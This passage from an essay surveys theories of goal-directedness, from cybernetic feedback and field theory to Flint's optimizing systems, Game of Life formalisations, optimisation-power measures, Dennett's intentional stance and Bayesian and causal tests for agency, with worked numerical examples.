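A system that fails every time is less of a problem for the feedback account. Nissen complained that theories like Braithwaite's rest on "trial and success", because an observer can identify a goal only after seeing similar systems reach it. Yet the 1943 paper includes a machine that always fails. It steers towards a moving light but overshoots, corrects too strongly and swings further each time until it misses altogether. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare it to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, whose hand shakes more and more as it brings a glass of water to the mouth. One can tell from how the machine works that it is directed at the light, because it responds to the light's direction and would hit the light with enough damping. This doesn't require supposing that the machine contains a representation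 of the light.

Ehring's example of a bird of prey that regularly wounds its victims without killing them is a harder case. Judged by results, the bird's goal is to wound. Observers could check whether it keeps attacking after it has wounded its prey, since an animal that only wanted to wound would have no reason to continue. Ernst Mayr, a biologist who defended a rival theory of goals, similarly held that a goal-directed process stops when it reaches its endpoint. But if the prey always escapes and the bird always gives up, the bird's behaviour will not show whether it was trying to wound or to kill.

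Scheffler's cat also raises the problem of multiple goals. It would have gone to a bowl of cream as readily as it would have chased a mouse, and its crouching is compatible with either goal. Experiments can sometimes separate the candidates. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha 2022) discusses freshwater plankton that change their depth during the day, which keeps the light around them roughly constant and probably also helps them avoid predators. Experimenters can use artificial lights to test which of these the movement tracks. If the plankton follow the light even when it is no longer related to predators, then constant light is the goal on a feedback account, and avoiding predators is the advantage for which evolution favoured the behaviour. The waiting cat can't be tested this way, because neither a mouse nor cream is guiding its movements.

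Cases where the goal is absent are therefore the strongest reason to bring in an internal representation. Multiple goals are a reason only when no experiment on the feedback can tell them apart, and repeated failure is hardly a reason if we know how the mechanism works.

Okasha goes further. He thinks that attempts to define goals by behaviour have failed, and that goal-directed processes have something real in common only if each involves an internal state that represents the endpoint and helps to bring it about. Otherwise, he thinks, people are projecting goals onto nature. He also notes that human behaviour is often neither persistent nor plastic, since people change their minds and give up. This is true, but someone who gives up after an hour may have been persistent for that hour, and a theory of goals need not require goals to be permanent.

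Observers can also easily see representations where there are none. Okasha describes Portia spiders, which scan the terrain and then take long detours to reach their prey, even losing sight of it on the way. Experiments indicate that the spiders use a rule of thumb, choosing their direction at each moment according to whether horizontal lines are in view, though they appear to be following a plan.

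A less drastic response is to accept two kinds of goal-directedness. A system is *explicitly* goal-directed when it represents its goal. *Implicit* goal-directedness is coherent dynamical convergence, in which the system's causal organisation makes its behaviour converge on a result despite disturbances and different starting conditions, whether or not anything inside it represents that result. A torpedo and an amoeba can have implicit goals. Looking for the philosopher's stone requires an explicit goal, because a system can't converge on something that could never exist. This division accepts that the hardest cases require representation, but doesn't treat them as the model for all the others. It also makes the spider easier to describe, since the spider converges on its prey whatever the experiments show about its planning.

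### Direction from a surrounding field

These replies all place the source of direction inside the system, whereas McShea's *field theory* places it in a larger physical structure that the goal-directed entity moves within. The field of sound spreading from the ship guides the torpedo, the chemical gradient around food guides a bacterium, and the shape of a wall guides someone feeling along it for a light switch in the dark. The field has to extend over a wide area, so that it can redirect the entity wherever a disturbance takes it, and it has to be stable for a long time relative to the entity's movements.

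McShea's most detailed example is a sea turtle returning to breed on the beach where it hatched. The turtle uses the earth's magnetic field to find its way from hundreds of miles away. If a current carries it off course, the field still gives it the information to correct its heading. McShea accepts that the turtle's brain is essential, but argues that the brain could not guide the turtle to the beach without the field.

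The theory explains well how persistence and plasticity are possible, since a system can't correct its course without information about where it is. It explains less well why a system has one goal and not another. Young turtles appear to imprint on the magnetic conditions where they hatch, so two turtles from different beaches could swim through the same water and head in different directions. Each uses the magnetic field to detect where it is, but its direction depends on what it learned after hatching. Similarly, the sound around a ship would guide a torpedo away from it just as well if someone reversed the connection to the rudder.

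McShea aims to identify a structure that nearly all goal-directed systems share, not to define goal-directedness. He uses it to argue that many large-scale evolutionary trends are goal-directed, because natural selection acts as an ecological field that pushes lineages back towards a trend after a disturbance. This involves no intention and doesn't make any outcome inevitable. If persistence and plasticity are the only criteria, the concept of goal-directedness can extend even to evolutionary trends.

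### Goals that come from staying alive

Some biologists and philosophers think that accounts of this kind leave out where a goal comes from. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) observe that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all return to a stable pattern. They argue that if every state an observer could pick out as preferred gave a system agency, we could not distinguish standards the system generates itself from those a user imposes on it. A thermostat's user chooses the temperature it should maintain, whereas a cell must keep its membrane and chemistry going to continue existing, whatever anyone thinks of it. López-Díaz and Gershenson therefore tie goal-directedness to viability, by which they mean that a goal-directed system attains or maintains the organisation its continued existence depends on. They think agency also requires the system to anticipate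 possible futures and adjust how it interacts with its surroundings accordingly.

On this view, called the *organisational* approach, the heart's function is to pump blood because the liver, the lungs and the rest of the body depend on it to do so, and the heart depends on them in turn. This mutual dependence gives failure an objective meaning, which it lacked in the case of the ball in the bowl.

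This applies less obviously to reaching for a cup, which makes little difference to anyone's survival. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, answer that behaviour has a self-maintaining organisation of its own. A habit strengthens the nerves and muscles that produce it. A single habit is more like a parasite than a subject, but a large web of interdependent habits can be more or less well ordered. Goals are temporary attractors within this web, and some goals serve other goals.

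Barandiaran and Rama set three minimal requirements for goal-directed behaviour. The system must start an action and tie it to a particular goal. While acting, it must compensate for disturbances or switch to another strategy. It must also end the action in a way that makes sense given the goal, by registering success and moving on, by persisting, or by giving up coherently. The third requirement helps with the empty mousehole because it distinguishes a cat that responds to the absence of a mouse by leaving after a while from a torpedo that keeps circling in an empty sea.

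Barandiaran and Rama test the account on a mistake that babies make. After finding a toy several times in one place, a baby may keep reaching there even after watching someone hide the toy in another. They describe the mistake as a breakdown in coordination between the baby's goals and the patterns of movement it has learned, and do not conclude that the baby has no goal.

Rosenblueth and colleagues argued in 1943 that a torpedo is purposeful in itself. The organisational approach disagrees, because a torpedo does nothing to maintain itself and is destroyed when it hits its target. Defenders of the approach can say that the goal belongs to the navy that fired the torpedo. But sailors on the target ship would still predict its course from what it is steering towards, and a stray torpedo chasing the wrong ship would be just as dangerous, even though nobody gave it that goal. Living things also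 pursue ends that do nothing to keep them alive, as when a parent dies rescuing a child. Self-maintenance may explain why success and failure matter to an organism, but a system can steer towards an outcome even if the result doesn't matter to it.

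## Goals as states reached from many starting points

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a much larger set of starting states, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it on the way. The definition concerns only where the whole system ends up. It doesn't require a sensor, a special part, or the signal used in feedback accounts to measure how far a system is from its target.

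Let X be the set of states the system could be in, and let φ(x, t) be the state it reaches after time t if it starts from x. The system has a basin of attraction B within X, and a much smaller target set T within B. From every x in B, φ(x, t) enters T or gets arbitrarily close to it as t grows. If a perturbation moves the system to another state in B, it still converges on T.

A reviewer of the essay pointed out that the last condition, resistance to perturbation, is redundant, because a system pushed to x′ behaves just like one that started there. The remaining definition is close to the standard mathematical idea of an attractor. Resistance to perturbation describes how far the attractor's basin extends, and in which directions.

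The system includes everything that takes part in reaching the target state. Flint imagines a sealed chamber containing builders, food, materials and a blueprint. If someone knocks down a wall at night, the builders put it up again the next day, and the chamber still ends up containing the house shown in the blueprint. If a disturbance kills the builders, the system has left its basin, the set of states from which it reaches the target.

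Flint treats optimizing systems as a wider class than goal-directed agents, and he counts a tree as an optimizing system but not as a goal-directed agent. Using his definition of optimizing systems to define goals therefore goes further than he did.

### Finding the square root of two

Flint's clearest example is a short program that finds the square root of two. It minimises (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² = 2. The slope of this function is 4x(x² − 2), and at each step the program subtracts 0.001 times the slope from its current estimate. That simplifies to

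new x = 1.008x − 0.004x³

The estimate starts at 1.0, moves to 1.004 and then 1.00798, and is about 1.29 after 100 steps. Close to the target, each step removes about 1.6 per cent of the remaining error. After roughly 1,300 steps, the slope is small enough for the program to stop.

If someone overwrites the estimate with 5 after step 100, the next two estimates are 4.54 and 4.20, and within another 100 steps the estimate is below 1.6 and still falling towards 1.414. Overwriting a variable like this would make most programs crash or give a wrong answer. This one recovers because it calculates each step from the current estimate, whatever its value.

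The basin is much smaller than Flint takes it to be. Flint writes that the first guess can be any number, and includes in the basin every number the computer can represent. But the formula gives a new estimate with the same sign as the old one only when 0.004x² is less than 1.008, or when x is below about 15.9. Larger estimates overshoot zero.

| Start | Next estimates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none, because the slope is zero | stops at 0 |
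| 1 | 1.004, 1.008 | +√2 |
| 15 | 1.62, 1.616 | +√2 |
| 20 | −11.8, −5.3 | −√2 |
| 22 | −20.4, 13.5 | +√2 |
| 23 | −25.5, 40.5 | grows without limit |

Starting values from just above 0 to about 15.9 all lead to +√2. From there to about 22.4, which square root of 2 the estimate reaches depends on how many times it jumps across zero. Beyond 22.4, each jump lands further from zero than the last.

The definition still holds, since every basin has an edge. But knowing what a system minimises is not enough to tell where it will end up. The objective here slopes down towards √2 from every larger number, so it doesn't show the edge, which depends on the step size. Steps a tenth as long would move the edge from 15.9 to about 50.

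### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Flint compares optimizing systems in three ways. *Robustness* is how many kinds of perturbation a system can absorb, and how large. *Duality* is how clearly one can separate the part that optimizes from the part it acts on. *Retargetability* is how easily a microscopic change produces an equally robust system with a different target set.

A ball in a valley reaches the bottom despite changes in its position and speed, but not much else. It won't get there if someone builds a wall across the slope or replaces the ball with a cube. Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. The robot can lift the ball over the wall, so the combined system is more robust. He concludes that optimisation comes in degrees, with the ball near the weak end.

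The robot also makes the system fragile in new ways. Flipping one bit of its memory might disable it, whereas few changes that small would stop a ball from rolling. The system is also retargetable, because reversing a sign in the robot's code might make it carry the ball to the highest point instead of the lowest. Without the robot, someone would have to reshape the valley to change where the ball ends up. The square-root program is as easy to retarget as the robot, since changing a 2 to a 3 in its code makes it find the square root of three.

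Flint argues that a tree, unlike the robot and the ball, has no division between a part in charge and a part it acts on. A tree grows to its full size from a seed, a sapling or a stump, and replaces lost branches with new ones in different places. Its DNA isn't a separate part in charge, because every cell has a copy, damage to a few copies makes little difference, and DNA does nothing without the rest of the cell. Natural selection explains how trees came to exist, but it doesn't make an individual tree grow. To change the shape of a grown tree's leaves, one would have to alter the DNA in all its cells at once, but at the single-cell stage it would be enough to alter one cell. Retargetability can therefore depend on when someone makes the change.

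Some familiar objects don't meet the definition. A push puts a satellite into a new orbit, and nothing brings it back. Flint's essay contradicts this by also listing a satellite as an example of a system settling into a loop. Moving one ball on a busy billiard table changes where the balls come to rest, so they have no fixed target. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the water was there to begin with, so the target set is no smaller than the basin.

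Daniel Filan raises a harder case. A person trying to make money can't do so without a liver, so the liver might seem to count as an optimizer that pursues money. Flint replies that the person and the economy together form an optimizing system, and that there may be no answer to which part does the optimizing. It would be just as odd to ask whether a planet or its star does the orbiting.

People often need to know which part of a machine to repair or switch off. Altair (2023), in *Draft: The optimization toolbox*, proposes changing one region of a system at a time and running it again. If the system no longer reaches its target, that is a reason to think the optimizer is in that region. *Optimizer*, a short reference page, gives a similar criterion. But a person's liver would pass this test because the person needs it to reach their target, so the test finds the parts a system needs without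 showing which of them steer. Altair also notes that changing a patch of empty space might create something like an asteroid that later destroys the optimizer, although the optimizer was never in that patch.

### From whole systems to devices

If we consider only whole systems, it is hard to say what is special about a thermostat. Suppose a heater runs at constant power with no thermostat. The warmer the room gets, the faster it loses heat, so it settles at the temperature where the losses equal the heater's output, say 20 degrees. If someone airs the room and shuts the window, the room returns to 20. It has a basin and a target, just as the valley does. The difference a thermostat makes appears only when the surroundings change. If it gets five degrees colder outside, this room settles at 15, while a room with a thermostat and a strong enough heater stays at 20.

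*Feedback is central to agency* builds an account of agents on this difference. A device is agent-like if its behaviour makes the system around it move towards a target in a wide variety of environments. The essay describes three ways to build a self-driving car:

- A *non-adaptive* car follows a fixed list of turns. This works if the designers know the exact route and nothing else is on the road.
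- An *adaptive* car turns sensor readings directly into steering, for example by moving left when a vehicle on the right gets too close. A thermostat is adaptive in the same way.
- A *two-level adaptive* car simulates many plans for the next few seconds or minutes and follows one that works.

The last design has one feedback loop inside another. In the inner loop, the car's computer starts with a poor plan and improves it until it settles on a good one, much as the square-root program improves its estimate. In the outer loop, the car moves, the other drivers react, the sensors detect the new situation, and the computer starts planning again. Model predictive control, which the heating planner uses, works the same way.

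On this view, planning is only one way to make a system converge. A tree grows less where something blocks the light and extends its roots towards water that has moved, without any search that people know of. According to the essay, this doesn't make trees crude, because no machine can yet recover from as much damage as a tree can.

Planning also has a complication that simpler feedback avoids. Other drivers respond to what the car does, and the car decides what to do by simulating those drivers. So the computer can't predict the traffic first and then choose a route as though the traffic were fixed.

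Most planners also separate working out what is on the road from deciding what to do about it. With 1,000 possible arrangements of traffic and 1,000 possible plans, a computer that searched for both together would face a million combinations and would have to keep returning to its old sensor data. Separating the two jobs takes much less computation, and in the essay's account, beliefs are a by-product of the separation.

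The reviewer of Flint's essay thought his definition left out something essential, and suggested that agency is optimisation plus learning. An agent can steer towards an outcome without knowing beforehand what kind of world it is in. If optimisation alone were enough, bacteria and runaway global warming would belong in the same class as dangerous AI, although they call for very different remedies. Requiring a device to work in many environments only partly meets this objection, since bacteria can infect many different hosts and a thermostat works in many houses without learning anything.

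### A formal version in the Game of Life

*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (Krakovna and Kumar, 2021) makes precise the idea of one device in many environments. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A live cell survives to the next step if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Everything on the grid is made of these cells, so nothing marks where an agent ends and its surroundings begin.

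Krakovna and Kumar therefore specify the division by hand, taking a pattern p as the agent and a board c as its context. They write c(p) for the board with p inserted. A target P is a set of board states. The pattern p is *robust* for P within a set of contexts C if, for every c in C, a board that starts as c(p) reaches a state in P at some point. The basin of attraction of p for P is the largest set C for which p is robust.

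In Conway's Game of Life, the counterpart to the ball in the valley is the eater, a small motionless pattern that can destroy gliders, which are five-cell patterns that travel across the board. A board that starts with only an eater and gliders heading towards it ends up with only the eater. A glider resembles the satellite because a collision that redirects it leaves it on its new course. A block of four cells resembles the bottle cap because it stays where it is but is easy to destroy.

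In this version, perturbations are part of the context, such as a glider that will hit p after 50 steps, and nobody changes the board from outside while it runs. Krakovna and Kumar see this as an advantage because disturbances in the real world also come from other parts of that world.

Writing out the definition showed that it must limit the size of the target, or too many patterns will count as optimizing systems. Krakovna and Kumar originally counted the empty board as one, because stray cells that can't sustain themselves die out and leave it empty again. They withdrew this because the same thing happens in the empty areas around any finite pattern, so every such pattern would qualify. Any pattern is also perfectly robust for a target that is already met at the start. Krakovna and Kumar consider measuring a target's size by the number of states in the target set, the number of live cells,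 or the length of the shortest description, but find none of these clearly right.

Retargetability is defined in the same terms. A pattern is retargetable for a set of goals if, for each goal, a small change to the pattern makes it robust for that goal. The same set of contexts must be used for every goal. For example, a glider gun, which fires a stream of gliders, can be turned to fire into any quarter of the board. Turning it changes many cells, but the change counts as small because it can be described in few words.

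Krakovna and Kumar suspect that there is a tradeoff between robustness and retargetability. If a small change gives a pattern a new target, something in its surroundings might make that change by accident. For instance, a pattern that works as a computer gets a new target when its input changes, so it isn't robust in contexts that alter its input. But a designer can often protect the place where a system stores its target, as with a thermostat dial that people can turn easily but draughts can't move.

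### What the observer has to choose

Anyone applying these definitions must choose which features of the system to describe, because the laws of physics are reversible at the most detailed level, so two different states of a closed system can never become the same state. Daniel C (2025), in *algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, concludes that only part of a closed system can converge. An agent can make part of the world more orderly by releasing heat into the surroundings or by filling its own memory with a record of that part's earlier state. An agent that already has information about that part can use the information to put the part in order without adding disorder anywhere else.

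Even a ball in a valley reaches the same state from different starting points only in a description that includes the ball's position and leaves out the heat it produces. A ball released on the left slope comes to rest in the same place as one released on the right, but the two leave slightly different patterns of heat in the ground and the air.

For the satellite, much can depend on the choice of target. Thin air slowly drags down a satellite in low orbit, so it ends up as wreckage on the ground from a wide range of starting orbits. If wreckage is the target, the satellite and the earth form an optimizing system, like the ball and the valley. If the satellite has thrusters that correct its course, the target could instead be a particular orbit, and the drag becomes a perturbation.

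Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that agency can only be measured relative to a frame of reference, whose elements they call arbitrary. A frame specifies where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which variables can count as causes, what makes a goal meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. For a program that learns with a neural network, one could draw the boundary around the whole network and its random number generator, or around only the last few layers. Even the program's best possible policy can change with the boundary.

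Abel and colleagues are right that the choices matter, but "arbitrary" is too strong when applied to Flint's definition. Once someone has specified the variables, the target and the perturbations, whether the system converges is a matter of fact. The square-root program ends at −√2 from a start of 20, regardless of who observes it. Some descriptions are also more useful than others. An engineer who has to keep a satellite working will learn more by treating the orbit, rather than wreckage, as the target.

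Experiments can also show which features a system keeps constant and which it allows to change. Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, studied Lenia, a smoother relative of the Game of Life in which some patterns keep their shape while they travel. They blanked out regions of the grid so that nearby cells received no information from them. None of the four patterns they tested had been designed to avoid anything, but three tended to turn away from these regions. The fourth died when it met them.

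To find out why, Cool and colleagues placed a tiny blank patch at each point on a pattern's body. The patches that changed its direction most were next to those from which it never recovered, and large turns came only after long recoveries in which its shape was badly distorted. They attribute this to the rules, which draw the pattern back to its shape but do not favour any direction of travel. A disturbance that nearly destroys the pattern can therefore leave it with the same shape but a new direction. This suggests that the pattern's target includes its shape but not its direction.

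The experimenters still had to decide what counted as the same shape. They took 5,400 snapshots of each undisturbed pattern, and counted the pattern as recovered when it returned to the range of variation in those snapshots. They point out that Lenia has no obvious equivalent of energy, so Heylighen's requirement that a goal lie far from equilibrium would exclude Lenia. They suggest that the shape of a system's basin might be enough to say how goal-directed the system is, in which case the ball would be on the same scale as Lenia patterns and people.

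### Calculations that never correct themselves

Some methods usually called optimisation don't fit Flint's definition. To find the x that makes (x − 3)² smallest, one can set its slope, 2(x − 3), to zero and solve, which gives 3 in a single pass. If someone alters a number halfway through, the later steps don't correct it. Solving linear equations by Gaussian elimination also carries an error in one step through to the answer, whereas a method that repeatedly improves an estimate would usually remove it.

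These methods would count as optimizing systems if we treated the memory location that stores the answer as the system, since it ends up holding the right number whatever it held before. The same standard would also make a program that always writes 7 an optimizing system.

Leaving them out is more reasonable if the aim is to understand goals. Suppose the heating planner worked out its plan by algebra once an hour. An error would spoil that hour's plan, but the next temperature reading would start a new calculation, and the room would still return to 20 degrees. The outer loop corrects errors even if the inner calculation doesn't. The picture of a loop inside a loop therefore fits only planners that improve their plans step by step.

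Flint's view and the search view differ more sharply on a machine that compares thousands of plans once, picks the best and then carries it out without observing anything further. The machine would reach its target from many starting points, because it observes its situation before planning, but it couldn't recover from anything that happened afterwards. Hubinger and colleagues would count it as an optimizer, while under Flint's definition it is at best a fragile optimizing system.

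### How improbable the result is

Flint requires the target set to be small compared with the basin, but gives no threshold. He says the universe, which is heading for maximum disorder, is at most an extremely weak optimizing system, because nearly all its possible states are that disordered. Some goals have no natural target set. For example, a person who wants to be rich may always prefer more money. *Defining optimization*, from the research group Dovetail, says there is still no accepted formal definition. It accepts that anything with an attractor optimizes, but regards very simple cases such as the ball as boring.

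An older proposal, *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008), gives a number instead of a yes or no. It ranks the possible outcomes by how much an agent would prefer them and counts those at least as good as the one that occurred. Dividing this count by the total number of outcomes gives a fraction p, and the optimisation power is −log₂ p bits. If 1 in 1,024 possible outcomes is at least as good as the one that occurred, the optimisation power is 10 bits, because 1,024 = 2¹⁰.

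This measures a result, while Flint tests a process by disturbing it, so the two can give different answers. Someone who wants ten heads from ten coin flips and gets them by luck scores 10 bits, though nothing would have corrected a coin that landed tails. A thermostat scores almost nothing in mild weather, because the room would have been at 20 degrees anyway, but it would still have turned on the heating on a cold night.

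The score also depends on what one compares the result with. A room within half a degree of 20 is in one fortieth of the span from 0 to 40 degrees, which gives about 5.3 bits. If the unheated room would have been in that range a quarter of the time, the score is only 2 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) recommends the second method, comparing the result with what would have happened by default. One reader objected that working out the default is most of the problem. The reader also imagined two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. They take the same effort to press but get vastly different scores.

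Ranking outcomes also ignores how much better one is than another. One remedy in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is, and measures utilities from that of the worst outcome. But adding a terrible outcome that never happens can then push the score close to zero. Another remedy, adapted from Wentworth's work, gives scores that double if someone doubles the scale used to express utility.

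*Optimisation Measures* (2023) then shows that these difficulties are hard to avoid. It lists six requirements. The measure should change smoothly, should not depend on the units or the zero point of utility, should be zero when expected utility is unchanged, and should rise when expected utility rises. A gamble's score should also be the average of its outcomes' scores. Any measure that meets all six is expected utility on a particular scale, so people learn little from it that they didn't already know.

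Scott Garrabrant's proposal, which the same essay describes, drops the requirement about averages. It measures the smallest change from the default that would have achieved a result at least as good as the actual one. Suppose that by default there is a quarter chance of winning a red car, a quarter chance of winning an equally good blue one, and otherwise no prize. Making the red car certain changes the probabilities by 2 bits on a standard measure. Guaranteeing a car but leaving its colour to chance would have been just as good, and changes them by only 1 bit. The score is therefore 1, because fixing the colour doesn't make the result any better.

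None of these measures shows whether a system would recover from a disturbance. Altair suggested measuring that separately, for example by flipping each cell around a glider gun in turn, running the board for 1,000 steps and counting the gliders. He expected most flips would either make no difference or ruin the gun, but he had not run the experiment.

Yudkowsky uses disturbances for a different purpose from Flint's. He thinks a system is worth describing as an optimizer when people who disturb it can no longer predict its next steps in detail but can still predict a narrow final outcome. A coin that always lands heads doesn't need this description, because saying that it wants to land heads adds nothing to saying that it always does. Yudkowsky says this criterion concerns the observer's knowledge more than the physics of the system. A mind that could follow the workings of a human brain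 in detail might not need to think of people as wanting anything.

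## Goals as the best explanation of behaviour

In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett ties goals to prediction. But he denies that goals exist only for observers with limited knowledge, even if a mind that understood the human brain in detail would not need to think of people as wanting things.

Dennett distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. With the *physical stance*, an observer applies the laws of physics to the thing's physical makeup. With the *design stance*, the observer assumes it will work as designed. This is how almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. With the *intentional stance*, the observer treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants, given those beliefs.

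Dennett starts by assuming that a system believes every relevant truth it has had a chance to learn, and that it has basic desires such as food, comfort and survival. False beliefs and self-destructive desires need a special explanation. He also assumes perfect rationality at first and lowers the estimate only when the behaviour requires it. On Dennett's view, having beliefs and desires just means being a system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in many situations.

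Dennett tests this view on imaginary Martians who can predict human affairs by tracking every particle. A person who overhears Mrs Gardner on the phone, telling her husband to pick up some wine because he is bringing his boss home, can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martians can predict this too, but only by calculating every turn and near miss on the road. Dennett says that if they use physics alone, they also overlook something real. A stockbroker could order 500 shares with many different finger movements and tones of voice, and the market would respond in the same way. All of these would place the same order, and that pattern exists whether or not anyone needs it to make predictions. Observers can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective fact.

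*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) applies Dennett's criterion to machines. If we accept the criterion, then when it is very useful to describe a mechanism as an agent, that is good evidence that it is one. This is a reply to critics who might say that talk of agency is only a handy way to describe a mechanism.

This account differs from one based on convergence, because a system can be predictable in this way and never reach its target. A beginner who plays a chess champion will lose every game, but assuming that the beginner wants to win still helps to predict the moves. Dennett points out that a typical position allows many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen with any merit. The stance also covers the cat at the empty mousehole, because it allows for false beliefs. Conversely, a system can converge without having a goal. Orseau, McGill and Legg observe in *Agents and Devices*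 (2018) that anyone who describes a falling stone as wanting to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola. Newton's laws predict the whole path without reference to a goal.

The thermostat is a borderline case. Dennett calls it a degenerate example because the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so little about it is specific to heat. He then imagines adding an eye that detects people shivering, some knowledge of Winnipeg in December, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer. Each addition makes the device harder to use for anything but heating, and Dennett sees no point at which it suddenly acquires real beliefs. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes a stricter test called the unity condition. An animal looks for food in many ways, prompted by many different sights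 and smells, and its goal shows what these have in common, which a physiological description is unlikely to do. A thermostat fails this test because its switch accounts for everything it does.

### Comparing two explanations by Bayes' rule

Orseau and colleagues turn the choice of stance into a calculation. They call a system a *device* when they describe it by a mapping from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* when they describe it by what it optimises. Each kind of explanation starts with a probability of one half. If the agent explanations together give the observed behaviour a probability G, and the device explanations give it a probability D, then by Bayes' rule

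probability of agent = G / (G + D)

Suppose a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor and can see a piece of cheese at one end. An experimenter runs ten trials, five with the cheese on the left and five with it on the right, and the mouse goes to the cheese every time.

The agent explanation is that the mouse wants cheese and moves towards it with some fixed but unknown probability. If every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, the probability of ten moves towards the cheese is the average of x¹⁰ over that range, which is 1/11. The device explanation needs two unknown probabilities, one for what the mouse does when the cheese is on the left and another for when it is on the right. Five identical moves on one side have a probability of 1/6, so the whole record has a probability of 1/36. The probability that the mouse is an agent is therefore

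(1/11) / (1/11 + 1/36) = 36/47, or about 77 per cent

The agent explanation does better because one goal covers both sides of the corridor, while the device explanation must be fitted to each side separately. This is a very small-scale example of Bennett's unity condition. After 100 perfect trials, the probability that the mouse is an agent would be 96 per cent. For a mouse that always went right, wherever the cheese was, it would be only 1 per cent.

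Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle that they moved around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible agent had one of the balloons as its goal, and each possible device reacted only to its last move and the square in front of it. When the triangle ran in circles, the device explanation was much more likely. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The method also favoured an agent when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. On another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The method favoured a device for this run until Orseau and colleagues allowed for agents that occasionally change their goals.

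The triangle had no goals, since the experimenters chose its moves. The calculation applies to a pattern of behaviour, whatever produced it. The result also depends on which explanations the observer includes. If any computer program can count as a device, some devices will contain a planner and a goal, and the agent explanation can never beat them by more than the penalty for the length of the planner's code. Orseau and colleagues found that a different rule, which also penalises slow programs, could make everything look like an agent. They suggest compensating by penalising complicated goals more heavily.

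### Measuring how much a goal helps

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare a goal-based prediction with chance instead of with a device. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, starts with a utility function, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. Since an agent may be more or less competent, they consider every average utility that it could achieve. For each one they take the most random policy that achieves it, so as to assume nothing else about the agent. In a single choice, this policy picks each action with a probability proportional to

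exp(β × expected utility of the action)

where β measures how rational the agent is. If β is zero, the agent chooses at random, and as β rises it chooses the best action more and more reliably. The score is the average log-probability that the best-fitting β gives to the system's actual choices, minus the log-probability that random guessing would give them.

For a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best β is the natural logarithm of 2, because this gives a probability of 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8. The average log-probability is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing at random, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

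Applying both formulas to ten trials in the corridor gives these results:

| What the mouse does | Probability of agent | Goal-directedness score |
|---|---|---|
| always goes towards the cheese | 77% | 0.69 |
| goes towards it four times out of five on each side | 65% | 0.19 |
| always goes away from it | 77% | 0.69 |
| always goes right | 1% | 0 |
| goes left three times out of five, wherever it is | 56% | 0 |

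The last mouse behaves as if at random, but it still has a 56 per cent probability of being an agent, because Bayes' rule only compares two explanations and here neither is any good. The comparison with chance avoids this problem. The mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the same results as the one that always seeks it. MacDermott and colleagues say that making the score negative for a system that does worse than chance could fix this, though they leave it unsigned for simplicity.

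Doubling all the utilities does not change the score, and the score is zero for any outcome that the system cannot affect. It is also lower when a goal is easier to achieve. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a grid with a cliff along one side, using policies that were optimal for the task. Enlarging the goal from one square to three cut the score from 37.8 to 16.8, because more policies do well at an easier task, so success is weaker evidence that the policy is directed at the goal. When they used an algorithm to find the utility function that best predicted the policy's moves, the score stayed above 30. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the one it was optimal for described it better.

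MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system's actions are linked to an outcome only through some intermediate variable, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate variable as for the outcome. A system directed at the state of the world next week must therefore also appear directed at its state tomorrow. This makes distant goals easier to detect, but a high score doesn't show whether the system pursues something for its own sake or as a means to something else.

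### Changing what the actions do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that a method based only on what a system actually does can mistake an accident for a goal. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't change if someone fitted a wider pipe. They define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently.

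Their example also uses a mouse, this time in the middle of three icy squares. It moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If the mouse chooses left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.30. Now suppose the experimenter changes the odds so that the cheese is usually on the left. The two chances swap, and a mouse that cares about cheese will start choosing left once it has learned about the change. It should also switch to left if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips three times out of four, because choosing left then makes it more likely to end up on the right.

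An experimenter can use the same method to separate means from ends by giving the mouse cheese at random, wherever it ends up. A mouse that wants only cheese will then stop adapting to the state of the ice. If the mouse continues to adapt, it must want to be in a particular square for some other reason.

By this definition a thermostat is not an agent, because it does not adapt when someone replaces the heater with a cooler. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, since they would have built it differently if they had known it would control a cooler. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to most networks trained by reinforcement learning. A network's policy is fixed after training, but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment. They conclude that much of the goal-directedness of simple agents often comes from the process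 that created them.

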